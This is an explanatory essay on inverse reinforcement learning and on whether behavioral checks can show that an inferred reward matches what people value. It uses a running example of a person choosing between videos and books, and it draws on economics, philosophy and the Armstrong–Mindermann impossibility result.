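# Whether behavior can show that an inferred reward captures what people value

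## What is an inferred reward, and how is it checked against behavior?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that start from a record of someone's behavior and estimate a reward function that would account for it. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for better ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies this function, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The function is easy to write for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg or spending an evening well, which is why IRL estimates one from behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem in this form and assumed that the behavior was optimal.

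The demonstrator is the person whose behavior supplies the evidence. Most of the literature calls this person the "expert", though not every demonstrator is skilled at what they are doing. The demonstrator's policy is a rule saying what they do, or how likely they are to do each thing, in each situation. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains a record of what the demonstrator did, given a description of the demonstrator's world. That description covers the possible situations, the available actions, and the chances that each action leads from one situation to another. Most methods guess a reward, work out how someone pursuing it would behave, compare the result with the record, and adjust the guess, repeating these steps until the difference is small. These methods therefore already aim for agreement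 with behavior before anyone checks the result.

Many engineers take the simpler approach of copying the policy directly, without inferring a reward. One main reason to infer the reward is that a small change in the surroundings can make a copied policy useless, while the reward behind it may still apply. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a 2018 case in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The version trained by imitation failed completely. When trained on an inferred reward, the ant developed a new crawling gait. On a much larger scale, Google researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to recommend routes, with a reported 16–24% improvement in route quality.

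The other reason is to do better than the demonstrator. Suppose a driver wants to get home quickly but misjudges the traffic. Copying the driver's route would repeat the mistake, but a program that had only the driver's goal could find a faster route. This works only if the inferred reward includes the goal but not the mistake. If it treats the mistake as something the driver wanted, a better planner will pursue the mistake more efficiently than the driver did.

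### From choices to a number

People are not consistent. They choose one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday, so a method that infers rewards needs some account of how reward turns into choice. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better options are chosen more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in essentially this form:

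P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(b))

Here R(a) is the reward of option a, and the sum runs over every option b that the person could have chosen, including a. The parameter β measures how closely choice follows reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the option with the highest reward. So 1/β measures the noise in their choices.

Suppose Mara scrolls through a video app on 80% of her free evenings and reads a book on the other 20%. If the noise parameter is 1, β is also 1. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum and leaves 0.8/0.2 = exp(R(scroll) − R(read)). Taking logarithms gives scrolling a reward advantage of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

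Much of that number comes from the assumptions, so it isn't a direct measurement of what Mara values. Her choices depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so 1.39 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.39 and 100. Even that difference depends on the assumed β, because her choices fix only the product of the two. The same choices would give a difference of 0.69 if β were 2, and 2.77 if β were one half.

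The inferred advantage also depends on the formula's exponential form. One classic justification for that form is the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the formula from a version of this axiom and a few others, and points out that the derivation needs at least three options. Mara has only two, and with two options, any rule that makes the better one more likely as its lead grows satisfies the axiom. If the noise in her comparison followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same 80% would give an advantage of about 0.84.

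*LESS is More* (2020), a paper on modeling human behavior for robots, discusses a known flaw in Luce's axiom, which is that adding a duplicate of one option distorts the probabilities of all the others. Suppose Mara installs a second video app that is practically the same as the first. If her rewards stay the same, the formula now predicts that she reads on 11% of evenings instead of 20%, even though nothing about books has changed. If she instead keeps reading on 20% of evenings and splits the rest evenly between the apps, refitting the model halves the inferred advantage of each app over reading, to 0.69, although she spends as many evenings on reading and on video as before.

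The formula recovers the value of an action, including the value of whatever the person expects to follow from it. If an evening of reading makes Mara more likely to sleep well, and she takes that into account, then the 1.39 also reflects the value she expects from that sleep. To isolate the reward of the evening itself, a researcher must also know what she expects and how much she discounts the future.

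All of this concerns how to estimate the number accurately, assuming that Mara's choices follow her values with some noise. But she may love the videos, or she may open the app out of habit and regret it later, and the 80% figure would be the same in both cases.

### The usual checks

Researchers do test inferred rewards, and they have several ways of doing it. Most of these are forms of behavioral validation, which means checking an inferred reward by how well it accounts for behavior. The five usual checks are:

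- **Held-out choices.** The researcher hides part of the behavioral record, fits the reward to the rest, and sees whether it predicts the hidden part.
- **Changed circumstances.** The researcher fits the reward in one setting and predicts what people will do in another, for instance under a new price or rule.
- **Stability.** The researcher repeats the inference on other data, or with another method or training run, and looks for roughly the same reward.
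- **Simulated recovery.** The researcher writes a reward, has a simulated demonstrator pursue it, and checks whether the method finds it again.
- **Expert inspection.** Someone who knows the domain looks at the reward and judges whether it makes sense.

The first check, predicting held-out behavior, is the most common. An early model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample. But prediction does not require a reward, as a recent experiment shows. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people steered a pedestrian across a street, and in the other, 47 drove a car along a highway. The standard method assumes that people plan indefinitely far ahead, but Kim and colleagues let the planning horizon be short and vary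 with the situation. The share of held-out actions predicted correctly rose from 0.549 to 0.647 on the street and from 0.629 to 0.718 on the highway.

That is a real improvement in the model of how people plan. But plain copying, which uses no reward, scored 0.689 and 0.794 on the same data, and on the highway a simple rule based on time to collision did as well as copying. Copying does train directly on what this test measures, and the new method came slightly closer to people's overall success rates when the simulated pedestrians and cars ran on their own. Still, if a model without a reward can better predict held-out choices, a good score on that test can't be strong evidence that a reward is the right one.

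A reward with a perfect score is easy to construct. Rawat and Rust set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For Mara, this gives −0.22 for scrolling and −1.61 for reading, a difference of 1.39, and the formula returns her 80% probability of scrolling exactly. For a single isolated choice, this is the earlier calculation in another form. When actions have consequences, the method includes the demonstrator's expectations about the future in the reward for the present action, so the reward is generally wrong even though it still fits the behavior perfectly.

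Predicting behavior in changed circumstances is a harder test, because rewards that fit equally well in one environment can lead to different behavior in another. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, treat this as the central difficulty in carrying behavior over to new settings. Rawat and Rust cite two models that passed such a test. Researchers fitted them to the control group of a field experiment, and the models then accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Testing under changed circumstances seems to me the most informative behavioral check, since it can eliminate rewards that held-out prediction cannot.

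The inferred reward still predicts only behavior, though. If Mara keeps her habit on a new phone, a reward inferred partly from that habit will still accurately predict how she uses the phone in the evenings.

Stability across methods is also a limited check. Kim and colleagues found that rewards from their method and the standard one had average correlations of about 0.75 on the street and 0.86 on the highway, close to the agreement between repeated runs of a single method. This makes large random errors in training less likely. But both methods learned from the same choices and share much of the same procedure, so a mistake in the choices or the shared procedure would affect both rewards.

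Simulated recovery is the only check that compares the inferred reward with a known true reward. *IQ-Learn* (2021), a paper on imitation learning, reports a correlation of 0.99 between recovered and true rewards on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, from ten demonstrations. Two rival methods reached 0.90 and 0.72. Arora and Doshi recommend a more informative measure than correlation, which is how much worse the learned policy does than the demonstrator's when both are scored by the true reward. They add that this requires knowing the true reward, so it can only be used to test methods during development. Neither measure can be used to check Mara's inferred reward, because nobody wrote a true reward for Mara as someone did for Hopper.

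The street-crossing rewards show why experts find inspection useful. In all ten kinds of situation that Kim and colleagues examined, the inferred reward was higher for stepping forward than for standing still, although participants stood still more often in six of them. An expert would find this sensible because people who wait for a car to pass generally want to cross. But that judgment relies on knowledge of pedestrians in general, and an expert's guess about whether Mara prefers videos to books would be much less reliable.

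Researchers also often train a new policy on the inferred reward and watch how it performs. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) traces this practice to the earliest work on IRL and calls the field's methods for evaluating rewards ad hoc. Good performance does not establish that the inferred reward is correct. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) proves that its method yields a policy that scores nearly as well as the expert's on the expert's unknown reward, even though the method may never recover that reward.

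None of these checks uses an independent record of the person's values. With real people, researchers can compare the first choices with more choices, or get another person's opinion of the result. In simulation, there are known values to check against, but they are part of the simulation rather than a real person's values.

### The same question in economics and in training on human feedback

Economists began working on this problem earlier, in the 1980s, with dynamic discrete choice models. These infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions so that economists can predict the effects of policies nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust show that under common assumptions these models and IRL arrive at the same choice formula, but the randomness in it is interpreted differently. In the economists' version, Mara picks the best option every evening, and her choices look random only because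 an outsider can't see her passing moods. On the 20% of evenings when she reads, reading is better for her. In one early version of IRL, those same evenings count as mistakes, even though both interpretations can produce the same 1.39.

Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences and concluded that lowering the tax on new cars while raising the one on gasoline would leave most citizens better off. Forecasting car sales requires only a good model of what people will buy, but concluding that people would be better off also requires the inferred preferences to be what matters to them. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that conclusions of this kind depend on assumptions that are hard to verify, and that there is relatively little work on inferring rewards from people who are not fully rational.

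Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, uses the same formula. Raters see two answers and pick the better one, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they pick. Jeon and colleagues treat this as a choice from a set of two, whereas a demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done. The reward model then replaces the raters' judgment during training, so any error in it becomes part of what the chatbot learns to pursue.

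The parameter β can represent only one kind of human error, inconsistency. Suppose 80% of raters pick the longer of two equally good answers because length looks like effort. The model can't distinguish this from a real difference in quality, and with β at 1 it gives the longer answer a reward advantage of 1.39. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β from one comparison to the next so that less trustworthy choices count for less. This requires deciding which choices are less trustworthy, and a table of who picked what does not contain that information.

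## What would an inferred reward have to match?

Calling a choice untrustworthy implies that it misrepresents something, but researchers rarely say what. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They hadn't planned to check whether each paper defined values, and added that question only after seeing how few did.

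The word "preference" can mean several things, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Someone who says that Mara prefers videos to books might mean that she tends to choose videos, likes them more, or judges them better on the whole. An inferred reward could match her choices without matching her judgment.

### Five candidates

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed an approach, now called revealed preference, that avoids claims about what goes on in people's heads. Under it, Mara prefers scrolling to reading if she scrolls when she could have read. The theory requires only consistency: if she scrolls when a book is available, she must not choose the book another time when she could scroll. Mara breaks that rule one evening in five, and Boltzmann models allow for such inconsistency by working with frequencies. If an inferred reward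 only has to match actual choices, her 1.39 just summarizes her evenings, and scrolling out of habit can't make it wrong.

One problem with this target is that choices also depend on beliefs. If Mara leaves a novel unopened because she wrongly thinks it is dull, her choice is poor evidence of whether she would rather read it than scroll. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) calls revealed preference theory completely untenable.

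The economist John Harsanyi allowed for mistakes by defining a person's "true" preferences as the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Suppose Mara thinks videos help her sleep, but they keep her awake. Her true preference might be for reading, even if she has never acted on it. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed the more psychological test of whether a desire would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. Mara's urge to open the app would fail this test if it faded once she had pictured enough tired mornings.

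But full information might change Mara too much. If she knew every relevant fact, she would know how every novel ends and might see no point in reading one. Peter Railton, another philosopher, avoids this problem by asking what the fully informed Mara would want the ordinary Mara to want.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished the weight an outcome has in someone's choices from experienced well-being, which is how good or bad the outcome feels while it is happening. Experienced well-being is a separate target for an inferred reward to match. If u(t) is how good Mara feels at time t, the value of an evening is the total, ∫u(t)dt, over the whole period that the evening affects. A researcher could estimate this total by asking her to rate how she feels at random moments until the next morning. Choices can be a poor guide to these totals. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues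 had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds and, separately, for 90 seconds, with the water warming slightly during the last 30. Most chose to repeat the longer version, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and added more.

Hausman defines a preference as an all-things-considered ranking. Mara prefers reading if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks is relevant to its value, which could include how much she enjoys it, how she will sleep, and what sort of person she wants to be. She could rank reading higher and still pick up her phone without thinking. Hausman also denies that well-being consists in satisfying such rankings, even informed and rational ones. He considers them evidence of well-being, and good evidence only when people are judging their own interests and have their facts right. *What Preferences Really Are* (Angner 2018)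 rejects Hausman's definition and argues that economics doesn't need an explicit one.

Some things may also be good for Mara whatever she prefers. Philosophers who hold "objective list" theories usually include knowledge, friendship and health. If they are right, and novels deepen her understanding of other people, then reading is good for her even if she would choose videos after full reflection. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper on AI alignment, similarly argues against aligning AI with aggregated human preferences, because even coherent ones often push societies toward dysfunction. Bridgers, writing on the Alignment Forum, takes nearly the opposite view, that an action no human would endorse even under the best conditions is by definition not in line with human values.

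### Choosing against one's own welfare

Economists often assume that people choose what is best for them, so that choices reveal welfare. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, argued that this can fail even when people are well informed and thinking clearly. He distinguished two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. In sympathy, another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping them also helps you. In commitment, you do something because you think you should, even though you expect that another choice would leave you better off.

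Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first is annoyed and says he would have taken the small one. The second asks why he is complaining, since that is the one he got. If the first boy had been acting from sympathy, he would have lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that taking the small apple would have been a sacrifice for the sake of good manners. If he had chosen first, an observer would have seen him take the small apple and concluded that he preferred small apples.

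*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes the essay's line that a choice can be a compromise in which personal welfare is only one consideration. Suppose Mara spends some of her reading evenings on a friend's dreary manuscript because she promised to read it. Those evenings still count toward her 20%. A program that treated them as enjoyment would recommend more manuscripts, and one that treated them as a bias would help her break her promise. Both would be wrong, because she is neither enjoying herself nor making a mistake.

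Sen suggested modeling people as having more than one ranking. Someone can rank options by their own welfare and again by what they think is right, and can also have a view about which ranking they would like to act on. Mara may wish she wanted to read more, and that wish is part of what she values, though it may not affect what she does on any particular evening.

### Is there a consistent set of preferences under the mistakes?

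Harsanyi's target, or something close to it, has had a lot of influence on public policy. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler popularized "nudges", which steer people by changing how options are presented, without removing any. They want to make people better off by those people's own judgment, which they take to be what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Economists who take this approach treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the underlying preferences.

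Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that people may not have complete and consistent preferences underlying their choices. One of their examples is a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given a mug and asked at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The wording of the question hardly seems a good reason to value a mug more than twice as highly, but we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

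Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary cafeteria customer, picks whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently on the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings and tastes but no limits on information, intelligence, memory or self-control. For Sunstein and Thaler's standard to work, SuperReasoner's choice must not depend on where the cake is, since otherwise someone arranging the counter for Joe's benefit couldn't use that choice to decide where to put it. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but these facts may not settle which he should choose. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following the same inclination as Joe. One could insist that a rational person must have a ranking, but SuperReasoner could then make up an arbitrary one, which would hardly be a fact about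 Joe.

Infante and colleagues call the supposed source of consistent preferences an "inner rational agent", trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They object that nobody has given a psychological account of how this agent would arrive at its preferences. They do accept that some choices are clearly mistakes, such as a household buying from the more expensive of two suppliers that sell identical energy. Price ranks those two offers independently of anyone's opinion, but there is no comparable standard for ranking cake and fruit.

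Hausman replied that economists can identify mistakes without assuming an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health and knows that sugar binges damage it, but binges anyway and regrets it every time. Her concern, knowledge and regret are ordinary facts about her, and they seem enough to conclude that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational. One could then define her corrected preferences as the ones she would have if all her attitudes were consistent with one another, whatever mental process produced them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticize, but they hold that the example still makes sense only if there is an inner agent. Sugden has since defended this charge against other critics.

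I think Hausman is right about the binges, because the woman's other attitudes all favor fruit. Joe's attitudes might not favor either option. For people like Joe, the best answer is probably to stop looking for a complete ranking. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel discard choices they have reason to suspect, then rank one option above another only where a person's remaining choices agree across settings. They leave other pairs unranked. Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, argues that this framework withstands Sugden's criticism if economists rethink its normative basis. But a reward function can't leave pairs unranked, because it gives every option a number. It therefore ranks even pairs the person has never managed to rank.

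### Preferences that people form while answering

Psychologists have a related worry that a preference may not exist until someone asks about it. In a standard demonstration, people see two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, though choosing and pricing ought to rank the bets the same way. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, take such reversals as evidence that people often construct their preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available. Slovic, in an article of the same title, asks in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking produce different rankings.

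How serious this is depends on what "constructed" means, and *Values and preferences defining preference construction* distinguishes two meanings. One is that people calculate a preference when they need it. There could still be a fact to recover in that case, just as 17 × 24 is 408 before anyone works it out. Mara may never have compared a graphic novel with a cooking video, but her existing tastes might still determine which she would prefer.

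"Constructed" can also mean that a preference changes with context, which is a bigger problem. Infante and colleagues describe a 1998 field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. A researcher could fit one reward to the afternoon choices and another to the lunchtime choices, but the data would not show which reward captured what the workers valued.

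There may also be several layers of preference to choose between. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that people have preferences over different time horizons and at different levels of abstraction, and that it is unclear which should have authority. Mara might want to scroll tonight, to read more this year, and in general to be someone who doesn't plan her evenings.

### The case against preferences as the target

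Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should not take preferences as their target, partly because a preference ranks two options without including the reasons. Mara might pick a novel because it is quiet, because her sister recommended it, or because she wants to be well read. Each reason produces the same ranking, but they lead to different guesses about whether she would want the audiobook. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "values" to mean richer concepts such as beauty, humor and health, which both describe something and evaluate it. They think a system needs to grasp these concepts to extend someone's preferences to new cases in ways the person would endorse.

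They also argue that some values have no common scale. Their example is someone who can either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. An indifferent person would move for a small bonus, but this person might not. A reward function cannot represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal, which implies indifference, or unequal, which implies a preference.

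Their alternative is to align each system with standards that suit its role. For a general-purpose assistant, these are the standards of a good assistant, who doesn't pretend to be certain about what the user values, leaves hard choices to the user, and may refuse to harm other people. They think training on human feedback already works somewhat like this. Raters who pick the more helpful of two answers are applying a standard of helpfulness and usually aren't reporting what they would want as users.

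One reply is to keep preferences as the target but use informed ones, as Harsanyi did. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works for people who learn new facts, but not for people whose values change more deeply, for instance when they take up a new way of life, since their new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. Another reply is that a reward function could include each value as a separate feature with its own weight. That would preserve some of the reasons, but it still assumes that the weights can resolve every conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable in narrow settings such as grocery shopping, where people are used to trading quality against cost.

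I think their proposal also leaves much of the original problem unsolved. By their own account, a good assistant understands and respects the values of the person it is helping. So an assistant for Mara would still have to work out what she values, and someone would still have to check whether it was right. The proposal does reduce the damage a mistake can do, because the assistant would leave hard choices to Mara.

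### What behavior could confirm

If an inferred reward has to match what people actually choose, behavior can confirm it as well as it can confirm any forecast. The right tests are then whether the reward predicts held-out choices and choices made in changed circumstances.

If an inferred reward has to match people's informed choices, researchers can partly test it by changing what people know. They could show Mara how the videos affect her sleep, wait a few weeks, and see whether a reward inferred from her earlier evenings predicts her new ones. But they can't tell her everything, and someone has to decide when she is thinking clearly. That decision is a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as rational or valuable that researchers can't learn by observing her.

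Evidence can bear on how Mara feels from moment to moment and how she ranks her options on reflection, because both are facts about her. The most direct evidence is her ratings of how she feels and what she says once she has thought it over. Her choices are evidence only if there is reason to believe that she picks what feels best or what she ranks highest, and that is in doubt. For goods that don't depend on her preferences, a researcher can observe whether she gets them, for example by counting the books she finishes and the friends she sees, but the count can't show that books and friends are good for her.

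In some cases, there may be no true value for an inferred reward to match. A model with a parameter for dislike of losses could predict both mug valuations, $3.12 and $7.12, and pass every behavioral check, but it wouldn't show what the mug was really worth to the students, because there may be no such amount.

Validation would then have to mean checking whether an inferred reward is good enough for its purpose. Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could describe their work as regularization, which means tidying the data to fit a model. For example, an economist whose model allows one home per worker has to pick an address for people who have two, but that choice doesn't reveal where they really live. Similarly, a doctor treating an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey, and has to turn them into a usable ranking. It makes sense to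 ask whether that ranking is good enough for the decision at hand, but not whether it matches one the patient already had.

Another option is to validate only the comparisons that hold up across different times and ways of asking, and to count it as correct when a method gives no value for the rest. By that standard, a method that returned 1.39 for someone with no settled view would be wrong, however well the number predicted her evenings. If Mara really has no view about tonight, a program acting for her should report that and leave the choice to her.

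## Can behavior alone separate values from biases?

Suppose Mara does have a settled view about videos and books. How she spends her evenings reflects that view, but it also reflects her habits, her mistakes about sleep and how tired she is by nine o'clock. To recover the view, a researcher has to work out how much of her behavior comes from these other causes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that her behavior alone can't settle this, however much of it the researcher sees.

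### One equation, two unknowns

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns that reward into behavior, and it includes all of the person's biases, habits and limits. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's policy, π:

p(R) = π

The researcher knows the person's policy π and wants to infer their reward R, but doesn't know the planner p that turns R into π. Any pair (p, R) that produces π is compatible with the person's behavior. Watching for longer can't help, because the setup already assumes that the researcher knows exactly how the environment works and what the person would do in every possible situation.

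Their first theorem is that for any reward and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the policy π whatever reward it receives. Suppose Mara's free evenings are the five weekdays, and she scrolls from Monday to Thursday and reads on Friday. A planner that outputs this schedule whatever she values fits her behavior whether she loves videos, hates them or cares only about stamps.

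That planner is silly, but ruling it out takes an assumption about how people work, because her behavior is consistent with it. The probability of seeing π if the reward is R is an average over planners, Σ P(π | R, p)·P(p), and behavior doesn't supply P(p), the plausibility of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. This ambiguity is also worse than the one that remains when the demonstrator is perfectly rational, which researchers can mostly remove by watching the demonstrator in enough different environments.

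The damage this could do can be measured as regret, which is how much worse a policy does, by the true reward, than the best available policy. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever policy a program follows, there is some reward by which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. The worst possible regret is the gap between the best and worst policies under R, the reward that makes this gap widest. If the program's policy falls in the lower half of the gap, its regret under R is at least half the gap. If it falls in the upper half, reversing the sign of R makes the best policy the worst, and the program's regret under −R is at least half the gap. Mara's behavior fits both R and −R, so the program can't exclude either.

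Suppose a program plans Mara's evenings and rewards run from −1 to 1. If she values scrolling at 1 and reading at −1, a program that always has her read loses 2 per evening, the largest possible loss. A program that alternates between the two loses 1 per evening on average, whichever she prefers, and no plan can guarantee a smaller loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't solve the problem

Scientists face a milder version of this problem all the time. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists choose a simple one. A planner that ignores its input looks like the kind of trick that Occam's razor should eliminate. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They construct three absurd pairs that fit the policy perfectly and are about as simple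 as any compatible pair can be. For Mara, the pairs are:

- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything. Mara wants nothing and just follows her schedule. A program serving this Mara would have no reason to do anything.
- A greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever Mara in fact does and 0 for anything else. She is now perfectly rational, and her only goal is to keep to her routine. A program might hide her books until Friday.
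- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever Mara does and 0 for anything else. This is the greedy pair with both signs reversed. Mara now gets every evening wrong, and a program would have her read until Thursday and scroll on Friday.

Simplicity doesn't exclude the absurd pairs, because each is at most slightly more complex than the true pair, whatever that is. Running the true pair's planner on its reward produces Mara's policy, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest program for the true pair. Turning the policy into an absurd pair takes only a few more lines, to add either a planner that ignores its input and outputs the policy or a reward for following the policy.

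Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the true pair also leaves the behavior unchanged and adds very little code. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore barely helps to distinguish what Mara wants from its exact opposite.

These results are theorems, although the ones about simplicity hold only for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as negation and finding a maximum, take little code to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any decomposition people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their support for this is informal. A reasonable decomposition has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the decomposition would have to include that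 difference. People also disagree about what is rational. They give different answers to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Centuries of work on human rationality have also not produced a simple recipe for it.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate Mara's behavior, since her behavior presumably comes from goals and habits. The absurd pairs would then contain a copy of the reasonable one plus a few extra lines, and Occam's razor would narrowly favor the truth. The same seems to hold in physics, where nobody thinks Occam's razor is defeated by the law "whatever happened, happened," even though that law is compact once you have a list of everything that happened.

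That objection seems right, but it gives the true pair only a very small lead. Under the standard prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, so a sign reversal that adds three bits gives odds of only 8 to 1 in favor of the true pair. A language built around minimizing losses instead of maximizing rewards might even make the reversed pair shorter. Physicists can often run another experiment when two theories are nearly tied, but observing more of Mara's behavior wouldn't help here, because both pairs predict the same thing about everything she would ever do.

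Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single character "0" could stand for the reasonable pair, and every other pair could be very long. A less contrived language might have human psychology built in, which would also make the reasonable pair short. But choosing that language would amount to making an assumption about how people think. Simplicity still fails to identify the reasonable pair when it counts a program's running time as well as its length.

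### Mara's habit

The same problem arises in the model that gave Mara's 1.39. Suppose the log-odds that she scrolls are the sum of v, how much more she values scrolling than reading, and h, the pull of habit toward the app:

ln(P(scroll)/P(read)) = v + h

If v is 1.39 and h is 0, Mara prefers videos and has no habit. If v is −1 and h is 2.39, she values reading more, but her habit outweighs that preference. Both pairs predict that she scrolls on 80% of evenings, as does every other pair that adds up to 1.39. Observing another thousand evenings would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but it wouldn't show how much of the sum is v and how much is h.

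Now suppose an update makes the app take thirty seconds to open, and Mara's scrolling falls to 50% of evenings. The log-odds are now 0, and both explanations can account for the change:

| Explanation | Value gap (v) | Habit (h) | Cost of the delay | Log-odds | Evenings spent scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers videos, no delay | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| She prefers videos, with delay | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 50% |
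| She has a habit, no delay | −1 | 2.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 80% |
| She has a habit, with delay | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

If she prefers videos, removing the delay would help her, because it cancels their entire advantage. But if she watches them out of habit, she would be better off keeping the delay, which gives her a moment to notice what she is doing.

Rawat and Rust suggest that experiments in different environments may identify a reward. For example, one could put Mara's books in a box that also takes thirty seconds to open. If she simply dislikes waiting, and dislikes it equally before reading and scrolling, the two delays cancel out and she should go back to scrolling on 80% of evenings. If the delay instead weakens her scrolling habit, and she has no reading habit to weaken, she should keep scrolling on 50%.

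This would be a good experiment, but it works only if waiting is equally unpleasant in both cases. Someone who loves videos partly because they start instantly, but doesn't mind waiting for a book, would also stay at 50%, even with no habit. More data can separate value from habit only if we also assume something about how a delay affects people.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for people who misperceive outcomes. Suppose 40% of Mara's evenings on the app are good, but she remembers half of the bad ones as good, so the app seems to her to work 70% of the time. Assuming the same distortion for her other options, she will choose exactly as an accurate person would if the app really did work 70% of the time. An observer who sees only choices therefore can't tell the two apart. Biechy and colleagues simulated both kinds of user, and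 the best possible classifier did no better than chance.

Biechy and colleagues also let the observer intervene by making an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives up on it. A user with confirmation bias, who discounts bad results from an option they already believe in, keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types almost completely. But the observer has to know which kind of bias to look for. The test can't identify a user who overlooks some successes whatever they believe, and it is still an open question which interventions would expose a faulty memory like Mara's. They also point out that 16 straight failures would drive real users away, and they think nobody should fabricate outcomes for users.

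### Assuming the wrong planner

Researchers usually assume a planner and estimate the reward that goes with it. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, describe how this fails when the assumed planner doesn't match the person. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a method that assumes people know everything relevant will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill or may like the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

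Procrastination causes a less obvious error. Suppose someone has nine days to write a paper, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or not at all, but this person waits until the ninth. Steinhardt and Evans ran two inference methods on this case. One assumed that people are rational apart from random noise, and after six days it assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the paper. When the person finally wrote it, the method attributed the whole sequence to a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much the person cared returned roughly to where it had started. The other method allowed that people may give too much weight to the present, and it never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

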